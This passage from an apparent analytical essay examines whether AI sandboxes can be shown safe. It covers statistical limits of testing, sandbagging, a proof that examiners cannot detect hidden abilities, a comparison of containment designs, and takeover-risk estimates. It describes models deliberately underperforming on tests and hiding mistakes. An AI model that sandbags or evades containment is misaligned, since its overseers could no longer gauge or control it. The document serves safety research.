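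An adversary's attempts are even less independent, because the adversary learns from each failure. Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial rather than 100. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another, which made their separate runs dependent in the same way.

An attacker also doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a sandbox fails on one input in a billion. A test of 100,000 random inputs has about a 0.01% chance of including a bad one, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. The 3/n bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Without an assumption connecting the test to real use, a clean test puts no limit on how often the system will fail in practice.

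Skilled attacks can provide much stronger evidence than random prompts. Suppose a team of attackers can break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a simple benchmark might need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one such failure. But if the team could also break 85% of safe systems, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. Testers therefore need to know how often their attacks succeed against both kinds of system. Even a very good team can't show that the risk is zero.

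### Why tests cannot set an upper limit on ability

Some arguments for a sandbox's safety assume that the AI lacks the skill to escape. Tests can show that a model has a skill, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

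A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind's argument didn't rule this out, so its reviewers concluded that the test results were only lower bounds on the model's ability. They also found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) measured essentially the same thing, so passing or failing all nine was much weaker evidence than nine separate results would be. According to the Singapore Consensus, behaviour that undermines human control is now a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

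*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a related limit that doesn't depend on how hard the testers try. An examiner can judge answers only by differences they can perceive. Suppose an examiner can tell red from blue but not scarlet from crimson. A model that can also tell scarlet from crimson can call both "red". Its answers are then identical to those of a model that can't see the difference, so no test this examiner grades can reveal the extra ability. But the examiner will notice if a model can't tell red from blue, because that model has to answer both in the same way.

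Tests of behaviour can show that a model can distinguish certain things, but they can't show that it can distinguish nothing more unless the model cooperates. A second examiner helps only if it perceives a difference that the first misses. The proof assumes that the model knows what the examiner can perceive and imitates a weaker model exactly. Real models may imitate imperfectly, and researchers have exposed some sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by adding random noise to a model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart note that further training can bring out hidden skills, but only where people can supply examples. People can't supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of, so this training couldn't reveal a hidden ability to carry one out.

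A proof about the boundary avoids this problem because it assumes no limit on the AI's ability, but it can't guarantee that the real system matches the one the proof describes. So even if a working sandbox left zero risk, nobody could show that beyond all doubt.

### How the published candidates compare

Four kinds of system come closest to a counterexample. The table shows how each fares on the terms that must be settled before judging any counterexample. "Checkable outputs" refers to the filter that reports only whether an AI has supplied a valid proof of one theorem.

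| | Disconnected machine | Verified boundary (PocketFlow) | Checkable outputs | Typed permissions (TACIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Often left unstated | Met: any AI, any sequence of permitted types of request | Met: a hostile AI of any ability | Met: a hostile main model, but a trusted compiler and second model |
| Capability kept | Fails if nobody may use the output | Not measured against an unrestricted agent | Fails for most work | Met on most tests, with small losses on some |
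| Every route covered | Fails without shielding and control of staff | Fails: excludes timing, hardware and ways around the interface | Met only if the checker and its computer are sound | Fails: excludes timing and outside programs |
| All harm counted | Met only while nobody uses the output | Fails: excludes false or manipulative words | Partly: excludes false proofs, but not harmful uses of a true result | Fails: counts leaks but not wrong answers |
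| Period covered | As long as nobody connects it | Any number of steps, while the assumptions hold | One question | Any number of programs, while the assumptions hold |

None of them meets every condition. The disconnected machine comes closest to zero risk, but only while it is useless. TACIT has the best evidence of usefulness, but it prevents only some kinds of harm.

Some people would also count a sealed AI that never learns about people as a counterexample. The online post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* puts the risk from such a system at "arguably 0", but nobody could check that estimate without a clear threat model and a list of the ways the system could cause harm.

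Some failures in the table are more serious than others for someone trying to refute the claim. Researchers could measure how useful PocketFlow's agents are, and engineers could extend its proof to more of the software, but neither would stop an agent from giving false advice.

### Can anything refute the claim?

Some versions of the co-scaling claim may be true by definition. Suppose TACIT stops an agent from publishing a company's secrets and the agent still completes all its work. A defender of the claim could still say that the agent has lost the capability to publish secrets. By that standard every sandbox reduces capability, because a sandbox prevents things the AI could otherwise do. The claim then can't be refuted, but the company can no longer use it to predict whether a sandbox will block anything it wants the agent to do.

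The claim also can't be refuted if any remaining harm counts as proof of risk. A pocket calculator can give a correct answer to someone designing a bomb, so by this standard even a calculator isn't safe. Even if that's true, it doesn't show whether a more capable AI is more dangerous than a less capable one. A defender of the claim could also dismiss the self-driving car as not really capable because it can only drive. It's reasonable to restrict the claim to general-purpose systems in advance, but if "capable" just means "general enough to be dangerous", the claim is true by definition.

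A claim without a date is also hard to refute. *The Zookeeper*, an essay on AI containment, argues that "Capability eventually outruns containment". However long a sandbox lasts, a supporter can reply that the AI isn't capable enough yet. *The Scaling Deadlock*, an online essay, says it is structurally impossible to increase capabilities and restrictions together. It concludes that, above a critical level of capability, the only reliable restraint is to stop scaling, and presents this as "a testable engineering requirement". Testing it would require knowing where that level lies and what a restricted agent above it would have to do to prove the essay wrong.

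Opponents of the claim can make the opposite mistake by calling every sandbox that leaks misconfigured.

Defenders of the claim can make it testable by narrowing it. They might say that for general-purpose systems doing open-ended work, the lowest risk developers can achieve without losing usefulness rises with capability. This version predicts that expected harm will increase when developers replace a model with a stronger one, even if they keep the work the same and use the best safeguards they have. That prediction could be wrong, and no one would have to demonstrate zero risk to refute it.

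Redwood Research also makes bounded claims. It gives a figure for the risk of takeover at each level of capability, and it predicts that serious hidden misalignment will become plausible (more than 5% likely) well before the overall risk is as bad as a 3% chance of takeover.

These predictions are more informative than the claim that containment must eventually fail, but they are hard to check because nobody can run the world many times and count the takeovers. Researchers can instead check the steps in Redwood's argument, such as whether stronger models do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it, and whether companies give those models more access.

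The bounded version may be true for only some kinds of work. If we count only a harm that Moon and Varshney's proof rules out, and the proof's assumptions hold, the risk doesn't rise with capability. No such proof exists for medical advice. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes there, but it might also be better at hiding a deliberate one.
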